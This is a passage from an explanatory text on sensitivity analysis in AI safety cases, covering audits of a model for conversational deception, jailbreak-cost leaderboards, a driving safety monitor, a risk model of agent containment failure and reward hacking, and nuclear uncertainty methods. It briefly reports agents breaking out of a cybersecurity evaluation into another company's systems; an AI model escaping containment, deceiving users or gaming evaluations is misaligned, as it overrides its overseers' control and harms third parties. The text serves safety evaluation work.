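Attributing a change in the output to one input is harder when the output varies by itself. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so an evaluation's score can change between identical runs. In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) built software that records every choice behind an audit of an AI system, so that auditors can change one choice and run the audit again. They dealt with the variation by first measuring it between identical runs.

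The main case study tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation. xAI's Grok 4.3 played the user in 120 six-turn conversations, which covered six kinds of deceptive behaviour under four conditions, such as a user who relies on the answer or one who states a false premise. A judge, which in the baseline was GPT-5.5 itself, then checked each transcript against ten criteria and counted it as compliant only if it met every criterion that applied.

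The baseline compliance rate was 82%. Three more rounds of conversations with the same settings gave rates from 82% to 87%, and the team treated changes within that range as noise. Rescoring the original transcripts five times with the same judge gave rates from 81% to 83%.

Replacing the judge had a larger effect. On identical transcripts, the rate was 80% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 as judge and 95% with Grok 4.3. The rate also rose above 90% when GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Grok. It was about 80% when the judge could record a violation on loose evidence, and over 90% when the standard was strict.

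Two judges can also produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual transcripts. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were only two points apart overall, but they disagreed about 26 of the 120 transcripts. Choosing between them would matter a great deal to a developer who planned to use the flagged transcripts to find out what was going wrong, even though the choice hardly changed the total.

The team repeated the exercise for three other topics: how models represent disability, how they respond to people in crisis, and whether they infer sensitive personal attributes. Across the four topics, changing the judge most consistently moved the results beyond the noise, though it did not always have the largest effect. For crisis response, the way testers drew out the behaviour mattered most. The worst-case rate differed by more than 30 points from the rate for a natural mixture of approaches. For sensitive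 attributes, none of the changes moved the overall rate by more than about six points. An auditor therefore can't assume that the most important default in one audit will be the most important in another.

The choice of judge also changed which model looked best. The table gives the compliance rate for each model under each judge.

| Judge | Rate for Grok 4.3 | Rate for Opus 4.7 | Rate for GPT-5.5 |
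|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 64% | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 67% | 97% | 80% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 99% | 95% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge, second when Opus 4.7 is the judge, and last when Grok 4.3 is. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between two systems as decisive if a reasonable change of method would shift the results by more than that gap.

Unlike the inputs in the simplified example, a judge has no numerical scale, so an analyst cannot raise it by 10% or solve for its break-even value, and can only try a list of alternatives. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that such an analysis is only as informative as the alternatives it includes. If a safety case required 90% compliance, GPT-5.5 would pass with one of these judges and fail with the other two. The comparison would show that the verdict depends on the judge, but not which judge was right. To defend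 its choice, the developer would need separate evidence, such as a comparison of each judge's labels with those of human experts.

### A stable ranking and an unstable threshold

Sometimes a ranking stays the same under every change of settings. Timm, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four models. Their estimate depends on several defaults, including the number of samples the attacker uses to screen a candidate (eight), the share that must succeed for the candidate to pass (50%), and the success rate that makes a jailbreak universal (75%). They varied these and other settings one at a time, keeping the rest at their defaults, and reported the median cost over five types of harm.

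Whichever assumption was varied, Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break, Gemini 3.1 Pro was second, and Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than either. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the last two, so their figures are lower bounds and do not show which of them is more secure.

The dollar figures were much less stable. Gemini's estimated cost was $393 at the default settings but ranged from $285 to about $3,300 as the screening settings changed. Grok's was $164 by default and ranged from $120 to $925. The highest figures are for an attacker who skips the screen, so part of the range reflects a different assumption about how attackers behave. Gemini's cost fell from about $3,300 with no screening to $285 with three samples, then rose to $979 with 30, so a range plot based only on the no-screening and 30-sample settings would have missed the lowest cost.

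The ranking stayed the same because the settings affected both models similarly. Gemini cost between about 2.3 and 3.6 times as much as Grok at every screening setting, even though Gemini's cost varied more than elevenfold. A change that multiplies two costs by similar amounts has little effect on how they compare, but it can still move either cost across a fixed threshold.

Timm and colleagues label safeguards weak if the cost is below $500 and moderate if it is between $500 and $5,000. Gemini's safeguards are weak at the default of eight screening samples but moderate at 20, where the cost is $667. Grok's become moderate only if the attacker does no screening. The labels for the two strongest models are more secure, because even their lower bounds stay above $5,000 at every setting. The sweep therefore supports ranking Grok below Gemini and labeling the top two models "strong", but Gemini's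 label depends on the default number of screening samples.

Safety cases usually need the absolute level of risk. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm, and a ranking of models does not provide that. In the simplified example, suppose the first assistant has an added risk of 40 units and a second has 60. If there are actually 20 attempts a year instead of 10, the figures become 80 and 120. The first assistant is still safer, but the second now exceeds the limit of 100. With 30 attempts a year, the figures are 120 and 180, so both assistants exceed the limit although their ranking is unchanged. A developer who reports only that its model kept its place in the ranking has not shown that the model meets the limit.

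### Choosing a default from its own sweep

Developers also use sweeps to choose defaults. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) did so in *ARGUS* for their safety monitor for self-driving cars. The monitor checks a driving model's planned path and hands control to a more cautious system if it detects a hazard. Three settings govern the handover: the number of recent checks the monitor keeps (five), the number of hazard warnings among them that triggers a handover (four), and the number of consecutive clear checks before the driving model regains control (20).

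The team compared eight combinations of these settings in a driving simulator. Their main measure was a driving score, which rewards completing a route and deducts for violations such as collisions. The adopted combination scored 83.61, the highest of the eight, and the others ranged from 64.55 to 80.63. Only four of the other seven changed a single setting:

| Setting changed | Driving score | Share of necessary takeovers made |
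|---|---|---|
| None (adopted settings) | 83.61 | 100% |
| Three warnings instead of four | 80.63 | 100% |
| Five warnings instead of four | 68.72 | 66.7% |
| 10 clear checks instead of 20 | 75.15 | 100% |
| 40 clear checks instead of 20 | 79.73 | 100% |

The remaining three combinations changed the number of checks and the warning threshold together, so nobody can attribute their lower scores to either one.

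Changing one assumption at a time is still useful. Lowering the warning threshold by one reduces the score by about three points, mainly because the monitor makes more unnecessary interventions. Raising it by one reduces the score by about 15 points and makes the monitor miss a third of the necessary takeovers. An engineer unsure of the right threshold would therefore have good reason to err on the low side.

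The sweep gives much weaker support for the claim that four is the right threshold. It used only 10 of the study's 240 routes, because testing one driving system on all of them takes at least five days. With the adopted settings, the system completed 60% of the 10 routes without a violation, compared with 40% with a threshold of three, a difference of two routes. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs of each experiment, which reduces random variation but does not make the 10 routes more representative. The highest of the eight scores is also likely to be partly luck, since a combination of settings could score highest because it happened to suit these routes.

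The 10 routes are part of the 220-route benchmark that the team used for its main results, and the team tuned the same settings on a small calibration set drawn from that benchmark, so a good score on the benchmark is not independent evidence for the settings. This overlap does not undermine the broader finding that the monitor helps, because the monitor raised one driving model's score from 44.62 to 68.61 across all 220 routes, and 10 routes are too few to account for that gain. But the team did not compare other settings on the remaining 210 routes, so the larger test cannot show whether four warnings is better than three.

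The same problem arises when an AI developer chooses a misuse classifier's cut-off because it scores best on a set of test prompts, then cites that score as evidence that the cut-off is sound. The developer could instead choose the cut-off on one set of prompts and compare it with the alternatives on a second set, preferably written by people who had not seen the first. For the driving monitor, an engineer could also calculate how far a car travels while the monitor waits for its fourth warning, and check whether that leaves enough distance to stop.

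## Varying several assumptions together

In the simplified example, the added risk is 40 units a year against a limit of 100, and doubling any one of the four factors raises it to 80. Doubling two factors at once gives 160 units, doubling three gives 320, and doubling all four gives 640. The safety case therefore still holds if the true value of one factor is twice its default, but fails if this is so for any two.

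Doubling one factor adds 40 units, so two doublings would give 120 units and break the limit even if their effects only added up. The actual total is 160 units, and the other 40 come from an interaction, which Saltelli and colleagues define as a case where the effect of changing two inputs differs from the sum of their separate effects. Here the second doubling acts on a risk that the first has already doubled. With all four factors doubled, adding the separate effects to the baseline would give 200 units, and interactions add the other 440.

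An analyst can allow for the first problem by adding up the bars in a range plot. The second is harder, because runs that change one input at a time contain no information about interactions. Smaller errors can also change the verdict when they occur together. One factor alone could be 2.5 times its default before the verdict changed, but if all four defaults are too low by the same proportion, the verdict changes once each factor is about 1.26 times its default (the fourth root of 2.5).

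### How much of the input space single changes reach

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) offered a geometric proof that they hoped would be a "possibly definitive argument" against changing one input at a time. If each of three inputs is drawn as an axis running from its lowest plausible value to its highest, with the default in the middle, every combination of values is a point in a cube. Changing one input to the end of its range moves the point from the centre of the cube to the centre of a face. These face centres lie on a sphere that just touches the faces, and the corners, where all three inputs are extreme, lie outside it.

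For p inputs and a cube with sides of length 1, the sphere's volume is

V = π^(p/2) × (1/2)^p ÷ Γ(p/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The sphere fills 52% of the cube with three inputs, 31% with four and 0.25% with ten. Saltelli drew a stark conclusion from the last figure in UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). He wrote that the usual analysis of a ten-input model leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored, which he compared to "total blindness" about what the model does.

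The proof shows that when there are many inputs, most combinations are far from any tested point. The percentage depends on using a sphere to enclose the tested points. With four inputs, the smallest flat-sided solid that contains the same points fills only 4% of the space. The points themselves fill none of it, and the same would be true of ten thousand random points.

Nor does the proof show that a particular model does anything surprising in the corners. Three models with the same inputs and ranges illustrate this:

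- If the model adds its inputs, the single changes determine the result everywhere, corners included.
- If the analyst knows that the model multiplies its inputs, as in the simplified example, the single changes are again enough. Each doubling multiplies the risk by two, so two doublings must give 160 units.
- If the model is Y = X₁ × X₂ and both defaults are zero, every single change leaves Y at zero, however far the analyst moves the input. Changing both together can give any value.

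The geometry is the same in all three cases. Saltelli makes an exception for linear models, but an analyst has to know that the model is linear before relying on that exception. In a review of 280 highly cited papers, Saltelli and colleagues found that 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, while only about 7% had a clearly linear model. Given the proof, the analyst has to give some reason for expecting no surprises away from the defaults.

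### Corners and factorial designs

The simplest joint test is a single run with every input at its most adverse value. If raising any one input always moves the result in the same direction, whatever the other inputs are, no combination within the ranges can give a worse result, so a pass covers all of them. A failure is less informative, because the combination may be very unlikely. The analyst also has to know which direction is adverse for each input, which isn't always obvious. For example, assuming more persistent attackers can lower the estimated uplift.

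A two-level factorial design runs every corner. For the simplified example, with each factor at half or double its default, there are 16:

| Factors doubled (the rest halved) | Number of corners | Added risk | Within the limit of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 | 6 | 40 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 160 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 640 | No |

Five corners fail. If the analyst adds the default as a third level, 15 of the 81 combinations fail. The nine runs of the one-at-a-time analysis include none of those 15. The design gives every combination the same weight, whether or not it is plausible, so these counts are not probabilities.

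A factorial design also shows interactions directly. Raising the number of attempts from half to double its default adds 7.5 units when the other three factors are at half their defaults, 60 units when they are at their defaults, and 480 units when they are at double their defaults. A range plot shows only the 60-unit increase because it keeps the other factors at their defaults.

The number of corners doubles with each extra input, so testing every corner for ten inputs takes 1,024 runs. Engineers often run only a selected fraction of them. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, warn that the traditional fractions cannot separate one interaction from another or detect a curved response. They recommend starting with a newer kind of design, the definitive screening design, which pairs each run with another that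 swaps the high and low values and adds one run with every input at its middle value.

Such a design can take as few as 2p + 1 runs for p inputs, the same number as a one-at-a-time analysis with a low and a high value. With ten inputs, an analyst can use the same 21 runs to change inputs together. Using so few runs relies on most inputs having little effect. Francom and Nachtsheim report that the methods for picking out the important effects become much less reliable when the number of such effects exceeds about half the number of runs.

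### Morris screening

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, keeps the simplicity of changing one input at a time but repeats the exercise from many starting points:

1. Divide each input's range into a few levels and choose a random combination as the starting point.
2. Change one input by a fixed step Δ, rerun the model and divide the change in the result by Δ. This gives the input's elementary effect, [f(x₁, …, xᵢ + Δ, …, x_p) − f(x)] ÷ Δ.
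3. From the new combination, change another input, and continue until every input has changed once. This takes p + 1 runs.
4. Repeat from r random starting points, for a total of r(p + 1) runs.

The analyst then calculates two numbers for each input. The mean size of its elementary effects, ignoring their signs, measures how much the input matters. Their standard deviation measures how much the effect depends on where the analyst started. An input with a large mean and a small standard deviation has roughly the same effect wherever the analyst starts. A large standard deviation means that the response is curved or that the input interacts with another, but the analyst can't tell which from these numbers.

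In *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, Iooss and Lemaître (2014) applied the Morris method to a simplified model of a river beside a dyke, with eight inputs and five starting points. In the 45 runs, three inputs, including the river's width, had no influence on either output, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed them at their nominal values. For the first output, the height of the water relative to the dyke, the standard deviations of the inputs' effects were small, which suggested a nearly additive model. For the second output, the yearly cost, they were about as large as the means.

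Later tests confirmed both findings. For the water height, a far more demanding method using 70 million runs gave much the same answer as a straight-line regression fitted to 100 runs, and Iooss and Lemaître concluded that the extra work had been unnecessary. For the cost, the regression showed none of the variation coming from the height of the dyke, whereas the demanding method showed 18% coming from it, alone or in combination with other inputs. A higher dyke costs more to build but prevents floods, so a straight line fitted the relationship badly, and an analyst who relied on the regression could have wrongly dismissed the dyke's height as unimportant.

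### Sobol indices

The demanding method was the calculation of Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the result among the inputs and their interactions. The analyst first gives every input a probability distribution. If Y is the result and Xᵢ is one input, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var[E(Y | Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

The inner term, E(Y | Xᵢ), is the average result when Xᵢ is held at one value and all the other inputs vary. Its variance measures how much this average moves as Xᵢ changes. Saltelli and colleagues explain the index as the expected fraction of the variance in Y that would disappear if the analyst fixed Xᵢ.

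The total index also includes every interaction that involves Xᵢ:

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] ÷ Var(Y)

The total index of an input Xᵢ is the fraction of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew every input except Xᵢ. It equals the first-order index if Xᵢ does not interact with the other inputs. In the earlier model Y = X₁ × X₂, if both inputs are independent and average zero, each first-order index is 0 and each total index is 1, because the inputs affect Y only through their interaction.

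To estimate the indices, the analyst draws two independent samples, A and B, each with n sets of input values. For each input, the analyst makes a hybrid sample that copies A but takes that input from B. The hybrid differs from A only in that input, so comparing its results with A's gives the total index. The hybrid shares only that input with B, so the similarity between its results and B's gives the first-order index. The procedure takes n(p + 2) runs for p inputs. The inputs must be independent, because dependence would make it unclear how much of the variance to attribute to each one.

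### The indices for the simplified example

The simplified example needs no simulation. Suppose that each of the four factors is independent and lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, and that each has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its default. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then σ = ln 2 ÷ 1.645 = 0.421. For one factor, the variance divided by the square of the mean is

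v = exp(σ²) − 1 = 0.194

For a product of four such factors, the same ratio is (1 + v)⁴ − 1 = 1.035. The indices follow:

Sᵢ = v ÷ 1.035 = 0.19

S_Tᵢ = v(1 + v)³ ÷ 1.035 = 0.32

The four first-order indices add up to 0.75, so interactions account for the remaining quarter of the variance. Interactions between two factors make up 22% of the variance, and those between three or four make up the other 3%. The total indices add up to 1.28 because each interaction counts once for every factor involved in it.

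As in the range plot, the factors are equally important only because their ranges are equal. Suppose again that incident records narrow the estimate of the number of attempts, and that the 90% ranges are now a factor of 1.2 either way for attempts and a factor of three for damage per success.

| Factor | First-order index, equal ranges | Total index, equal ranges | First-order index, unequal ranges | Total index, unequal ranges |
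|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Damage per success | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Rise in the chance of success | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Share remaining after safeguards | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Better evidence about damage would now reduce the uncertainty most, and further work on the number of attempts would barely help. According to *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024), an analyst can safely fix an input at any reasonable constant if its total index is small. This is the most direct support a joint analysis can give a default, but it holds only within the distribution the analyst supplied. If the incident records miss most attackers and the real number of attempts is three times the default, the added risk still triples, from 40 to 120 units, and the safety case fails even though the index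 for attempts is only 0.02.

The size of the interactions also depends on the scale used for the result. Francom and Nachtsheim note that taking the logarithm of a model's output substantially changes what Sobol indices mean. The logarithm of the added risk is the sum of the logarithms of the four factors, so the interactions vanish on that scale. With equal ranges, each factor has a first-order and a total index of 0.25. The original scale is the natural one here because the acceptance criterion is in units of damage, but an analyst who reports "no interactions" should say which scale they used.

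Neither index depends on the limit. In the equal-range version, the result exceeds 100 units in about 14% of random draws of the four factors, which can't be worked out from the indices of 0.19 and 0.32. The decision in a safety case often depends more on the chance of exceeding the limit than on the variance. Iooss and Lemaître describe measuring sensitivity in terms of that chance as an active area of research.

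### Perturbing every coefficient in a model of agent containment

Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, tested a probabilistic AI risk model by changing all its coefficients together. They started from the July 2026 intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model counts such an incident only if all five events in a chain occur. The probability of each event depends on randomly drawn characteristics of the agent, its task and the controls around it. The team compared four sets of controls, from weak to strong.

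With 100,000 simulated runs for each set, the incident rate was 2.50% under the weakest controls and 0.30% under the strongest, a reduction of 88%. The 95% interval for the first figure was 2.40% to 2.60%. Ozer and colleagues stress that such intervals measure the simulation's sampling noise, not whether the model is right. Four times as many runs would halve the interval's width without adding any evidence about real agents. The team chose the coefficients and input distributions by judgement and did not fit them to data on real incidents.

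The team therefore multiplied each of the model's 16 coefficients by its own random number between 0.75 and 1.25 and simulated all four sets of controls again. They did this 300 times, with 10,000 runs per set each time. In all 300 repetitions, the strongest controls had the lowest incident rate and the weakest had the highest. The strongest controls reduced the incident rate by 73.9% to 98.3% relative to the weakest, with a median reduction of 87.3%.

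The strongest controls came first and the weakest last in every repetition, but apart from sampling noise, the setup guaranteed this ranking. Every control in the strongest set tends to be stronger than its counterpart in the other three, every weakness in a control raises the probability of some event in the chain, and changing a coefficient by 25% cannot reverse its sign. The size of the reduction could vary, so the range from 73.9% to 98.3% is more informative than the ranking.

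Random draws are also unlikely to test the most extreme combinations. Because the 16 multipliers are independent, their effects tend to offset one another. The chance that all 16 lean in the adverse direction in a given draw is 1 in 65,536, so 300 draws will almost certainly miss that case. A rough calculation from the published equations, with every input at its average, gives an incident rate of about 2.1% for the weakest controls. Moving all 16 coefficients by 25% in the adverse direction raises it to about 20%. Ozer and colleagues present their model as a way to compare controls, not as a forecast, and their results suit that purpose. A safety case that sets a limit on the absolute rate would need to address the ninefold increase.

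The analyst needs to justify the choice of 25%. Raising all four factors in the simplified example by 25% would bring the added risk to 40 × 1.25⁴ = 97.7 units, just inside the limit, but raising them by 26% would bring it to 100.8 and exceed the limit. A safety case could therefore accurately describe its result as robust to joint changes of 25% in every factor, even though experts might disagree about some of those factors by far more.

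In the study, the effect of weak monitoring also depended on the agent's capability. For agents in the second-lowest of five capability bands, moving from the second-lowest to the highest band of monitoring weakness raised the simulated incident rate from zero to 0.73%. For the most capable agents, the same change raised it from 3.99% to 6.20%, about three times as large an increase in percentage points. Results for the lowest band of monitoring weakness are harder to interpret. The most capable agents had no incidents there, but the next capability band down had a rate of 3.39%, probably because few simulated runs fell into those cells.

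### What the extra runs cost

The table compares the number of runs each method needs. The Morris row uses ten starting points, the top of the range that Iooss and Lemaître cite, and the Sobol row uses samples of 1,000.

| Method | Runs for p inputs | 4 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, low and high | 2p + 1 | 9 | 21 |
| Definitive screening design, minimum | 2p + 1 | 9 | 21 |
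| Morris screening | 10(p + 1) | 50 | 110 |
| Every corner | 2^p | 16 | 1,024 |
| Sobol indices | 1,000(p + 2) | 6,000 | 12,000 |

Samples of 1,000 may be too small. Iooss and Lemaître note that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. Methods that need fewer runs often give enough information, though. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) used Morris screening for a complex model of blood flow, citing earlier work in which Morris results agreed well with total Sobol indices.

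An analyst can also fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation of the model, to a limited number of runs and calculate the indices from that. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that calculating the indices takes almost no additional computation once the emulator is ready. Francom and Nachtsheim compared these approaches on a ten-input model of the strength of materials. An emulator fitted to 1,000 runs gave the same indices as two million runs of the model. One input accounted for about 70% of the variance on its own, and its interaction with a second input accounted for another 6%. A definitive screening design with 25 runs and Morris screening with 44 both identified the same leading input, and the 25-run design also found the interaction.

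An emulator can only reproduce behaviour that appears in the runs used to fit it. If a small region of the input space contains an abrupt failure, such as a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard at once, a smooth approximation fitted to runs outside that region may miss it.

For many safety cases, varying several assumptions together takes less work than it appears. A red-team exercise may take weeks, but its result enters the risk model as a number or a curve, which the analyst can vary thousands of times on a laptop without repeating the exercise. The team has to repeat the evaluation only when it varies the evaluation's own settings, such as the judge or the way testers question the model.

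A small factorial design can show how the effects of changing several assumptions combine. In the audit of GPT-5.5 by Fogliato and colleagues, changing the judge, the simulated user or the standard of evidence could by itself raise the compliance rate from about 80% to above 90%. These effects can't all add up, because the total would exceed 100%. Testing every combination of the three settings, with two options each, would take eight audits.

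A one-at-a-time check is sufficient in two situations. The first is when the model is additive, or nearly so over the ranges in question. The analyst can then add the adverse effects of the separate changes to the baseline and compare the total with the limit. To test for additivity, the analyst can run the model once more with every input at its adverse value. A result far from the predicted total means that the inputs interact. The second is when the margin is so wide that even large interactions cannot change the verdict. In the simplified example, doubling all four factors multiplies the added risk by 16, so a baseline of up to 6.25 units would stay within the limit at every combination of halved and doubled factors. The actual baseline of 40 units is more than six times that, so the margin is too narrow.

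## Best estimate plus uncertainty: from nuclear safety to AI risk models

Five of the 16 corners in the simplified example exceed the limit of 100 units, but that count doesn't give the probability of exceeding it. Nobody has said, either, how much of the uncertain range must fall below the limit. Nuclear engineers handle both problems with a method called best estimate plus uncertainty. They use realistic values instead of pessimistic ones, describe the uncertainty in each value with a probability distribution, carry those distributions through the model, and require a stated upper bound on the result to meet the limit.

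### Why nuclear licensing moved away from pessimistic inputs

The method was shaped by an accident scenario in which a large pipe breaks and drains the cooling water from a reactor. Emergency pumps must refill the reactor before the cladding, the metal tubes around the fuel, overheats. In 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission set a limit of 2,200°F (1,204°C) for the hottest point of the cladding and prescribed how to calculate that temperature. The physics was poorly understood, so the rule required unfavourable inputs. Analysts had to assume, for example, that the reactor had been running 2% above its licensed power and that heat from radioactive decay in the fuel was 20% above the standard figure.

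Experiments over the next 15 years showed that these calculations overstated the temperature by a wide margin. This was costly because operators had to limit a plant's power to satisfy an inaccurate calculation. They also couldn't put a probability on the margin, because combining pessimistic inputs produces only a single number. The inputs could also make events in the simulated accident occur in an unrealistic order, which made the calculation a poor guide to what operators should do.

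In 1988 the commission's successor, the NRC, let operators either keep the prescribed inputs or use a realistic model if they quantified its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. NRC guidance accepted 95% as a high probability. In 1989, experts working for the NRC published a worked demonstration called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, which became a template for later methods.

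Best estimate plus uncertainty is easy to confuse with probabilistic risk assessment, which is also used in the nuclear industry. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which covers many different accident sequences. Conventional safety analysis instead takes a short list of severe accidents as given and checks that the plant survives each one. Best estimate plus uncertainty is a form of conventional analysis. The analyst still assumes that the pipe breaks, but calculates the consequences realistically and attaches a probability to the answer.

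### The procedure

1. **Rank the phenomena.** Experts list the physical processes in the accident and rank each by how much it affects the result and how well anyone understands it. The analyst concentrates on the processes that matter most.
2. **Validate the code.** The code is the program that simulates the accident. The analyst compares its predictions with experiments, from rigs that isolate one process to scaled-down reactors, and checks that the agreement should carry over to a full-size plant.
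3. **Assign input distributions.** The scatter between predictions and measurements shows how far off each equation in the code might be. Plant records supply ranges for starting conditions such as pressure.
4. **Propagate the uncertainty.** The analyst draws a value for every input at random, runs the code, and repeats.
5. **Compare an upper bound with the limit.** Analysts commonly use a 95/95 bound, a value that they can be 95% confident is at or above the 95th percentile of the results.

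Choosing the input distributions takes judgement even when the code is well tested. In the 2000s an OECD programme called BEMUSE had about ten teams analyse the same reactor experiment. Their uncertainty bands differed markedly, largely because the teams chose different inputs and ranges.

### Where the 59 runs come from

A full accident simulation was too slow to run thousands of times on 1980s computers. Analysts at GRS, a German reactor safety institute, solved the problem with a formula that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1941.

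Each random run has a 95% chance of producing a result below the true 95th percentile, wherever that percentile lies. The chance that all n independent runs fall below it is 0.95ⁿ. If at least one run does not, the highest result is at or above the percentile and can serve as the upper bound. The analyst therefore needs

1 − 0.95ⁿ ≥ 0.95

With 58 runs the left side is 0.949, which is just too low. With 59 it is 0.9515, so 59 runs are enough. The number doesn't depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the results' distribution. It does depend on several conditions:

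- The analyst draws the runs independently and at random. Hand-picked corners do not qualify.
- The analyst fixes the number of runs in advance and keeps them all. Repeating the batch and reporting the more favourable one would void the guarantee, as would dropping runs in which the code crashed.
- The bound covers one result. Bounding three results at once, such as temperature, oxidation and hydrogen production, takes 124 runs.
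- The code and the input distributions are right. The 95% confidence covers only the luck of the draw.

Inputs may depend on one another, provided the analyst draws them together in a way that reflects the dependence.

The same arithmetic applies to pass-or-fail tests. If 59 attacks on a safeguard all fail, a developer can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of such attacks would succeed. Lowering that limit to 0.1% with the same confidence takes 2,995 failed attacks in a row. Both figures assume that the tested attacks are a random sample of those the safeguard will face. A red team's attacks are not a random sample, because its members choose their methods, learn from one another and stop when the contract ends.

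Nuclear analysts now also use machine learning to reduce the computation these analyses require. Some train a neural network on runs of the code and sample the network instead, as with the emulators described earlier. Others train networks on experimental data to replace an equation inside the code, such as the one that predicts when boiling water stops cooling a fuel rod effectively. Either way, the analyst has to count the network's error as another uncertainty and show that the network is used only within the conditions its training data covers.

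### The simplified example against different criteria

The simplified example runs instantly, so nobody needs to limit it to 59 runs, and with lognormal factors it needs no simulation at all. Suppose again that the four factors are independent and that each has a 90% chance of lying between half and double its default. Their product is also lognormal. Its median is 40 units, and the standard deviation of its logarithm is s = √4 × 0.421 = 0.843. The other results follow:

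mean = 40 × exp(s²/2) = 57

95th percentile = 40 × exp(1.645s) = 160

chance of exceeding 100 = 1 − Φ(ln 2.5 ÷ s) = 14%

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Whether the assistant passes now depends on which statistic has to stay below the limit:

| Statistic that must be below 100 units | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 | Pass |
| Mean | 57 | Pass |
| 90th percentile | 118 | Fail |
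| 95th percentile | 160 | Fail |
| Highest of 59 random runs | Typically about 270 | Fail |

With the same model and inputs, a developer would pass under the limit on expected harm in Clymer and colleagues' template but fail under the nuclear criterion. The criterion has to be set before anyone sees the results, because someone who has seen them can choose the verdict by choosing the statistic.

The mean is 57 rather than 40 because high values of a skewed distribution pull it up more than low values pull it down. A developer who multiplies four default values and calls the product "expected harm" would understate the mean by 30%. The last row shows that with only 59 runs, the highest result is a safe upper bound on the 95th percentile but is usually far above it. With 93 runs, the analyst can use the second-highest result instead, which is typically about 235.

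All these figures assume that the factors vary independently. They might not. A jailbreak that spreads online could increase the number of attempts and also the share of the assistant's help that gets past the safeguards. If every pair of factors has the same correlation ρ between their logarithms, the variance of the logarithm of the added risk is 4σ²(1 + 3ρ), where σ is 0.421. The median stays at 40 units, but the other results change:

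| Correlation (ρ) | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 160 | 14% |
| 0.25 | 74 | 250 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 97 | 358 | 25% |
| 1 | 166 | 640 | 29% |

Complete dependence nearly triples the mean without changing the default value or range of any factor. The mean reaches the limit at a correlation of about 0.53, which is the break-even value for the independence assumption. Dependence can also lower the mean, for example if a surge in attempts came mostly from less capable people, so that more attempts went with a lower chance of success.

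### SaferAI's six steps

In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which sets out a general procedure that has much in common with the nuclear one. Barrett and colleagues applied it to nine kinds of cyber attack. The paper cites the nuclear industry's use of expert elicitation and Monte Carlo simulation but does not mention best estimate plus uncertainty, so the link between the two methods is an analogy.

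To choose scenarios, the team combined types of attacker, target and attack, which gave 560 possibilities in the cyber case. They kept a small set of realistic, distinct scenarios, mostly familiar from past incidents, in which they expected AI to make a difference.

**Building the models.** Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is itself a product of steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics:

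P(success) = Π P(step i succeeds | the previous step succeeded, AI capability)

For the baseline, the team estimated each factor in a world where attackers get no significant help from AI. They used incident data, case studies and reports from governments and security companies. A cybersecurity expert reviewed every model.

Two benchmarks were selected as indicators of capability. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

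**Estimating the effect of AI.** Experts estimated each factor for attackers with full access to an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They could revise their answers after a group discussion.

To propagate the estimates, the team fitted a distribution to each answer and drew from the distributions at random. They used beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for probabilities and PERT distributions for quantities such as damage. The mean of a PERT distribution is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where a is the lower bound, m is the best guess and b is the upper bound. With bounds of 300 and 3,000 units and a best guess of 1,000, the mean is about 1,217.

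In each draw, the simulation uses one randomly chosen expert's values for all the factors. This preserves the tendency of some experts to give high answers throughout. Suppose one expert puts all four factors of the simplified example at half their defaults and another puts them all at double. Taking all four values from the same expert gives either 2.5 or 640 units, with a mean of 321. Choosing an expert separately for each factor would give a mean of 98, just inside the limit.

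### Nine cyber scenarios

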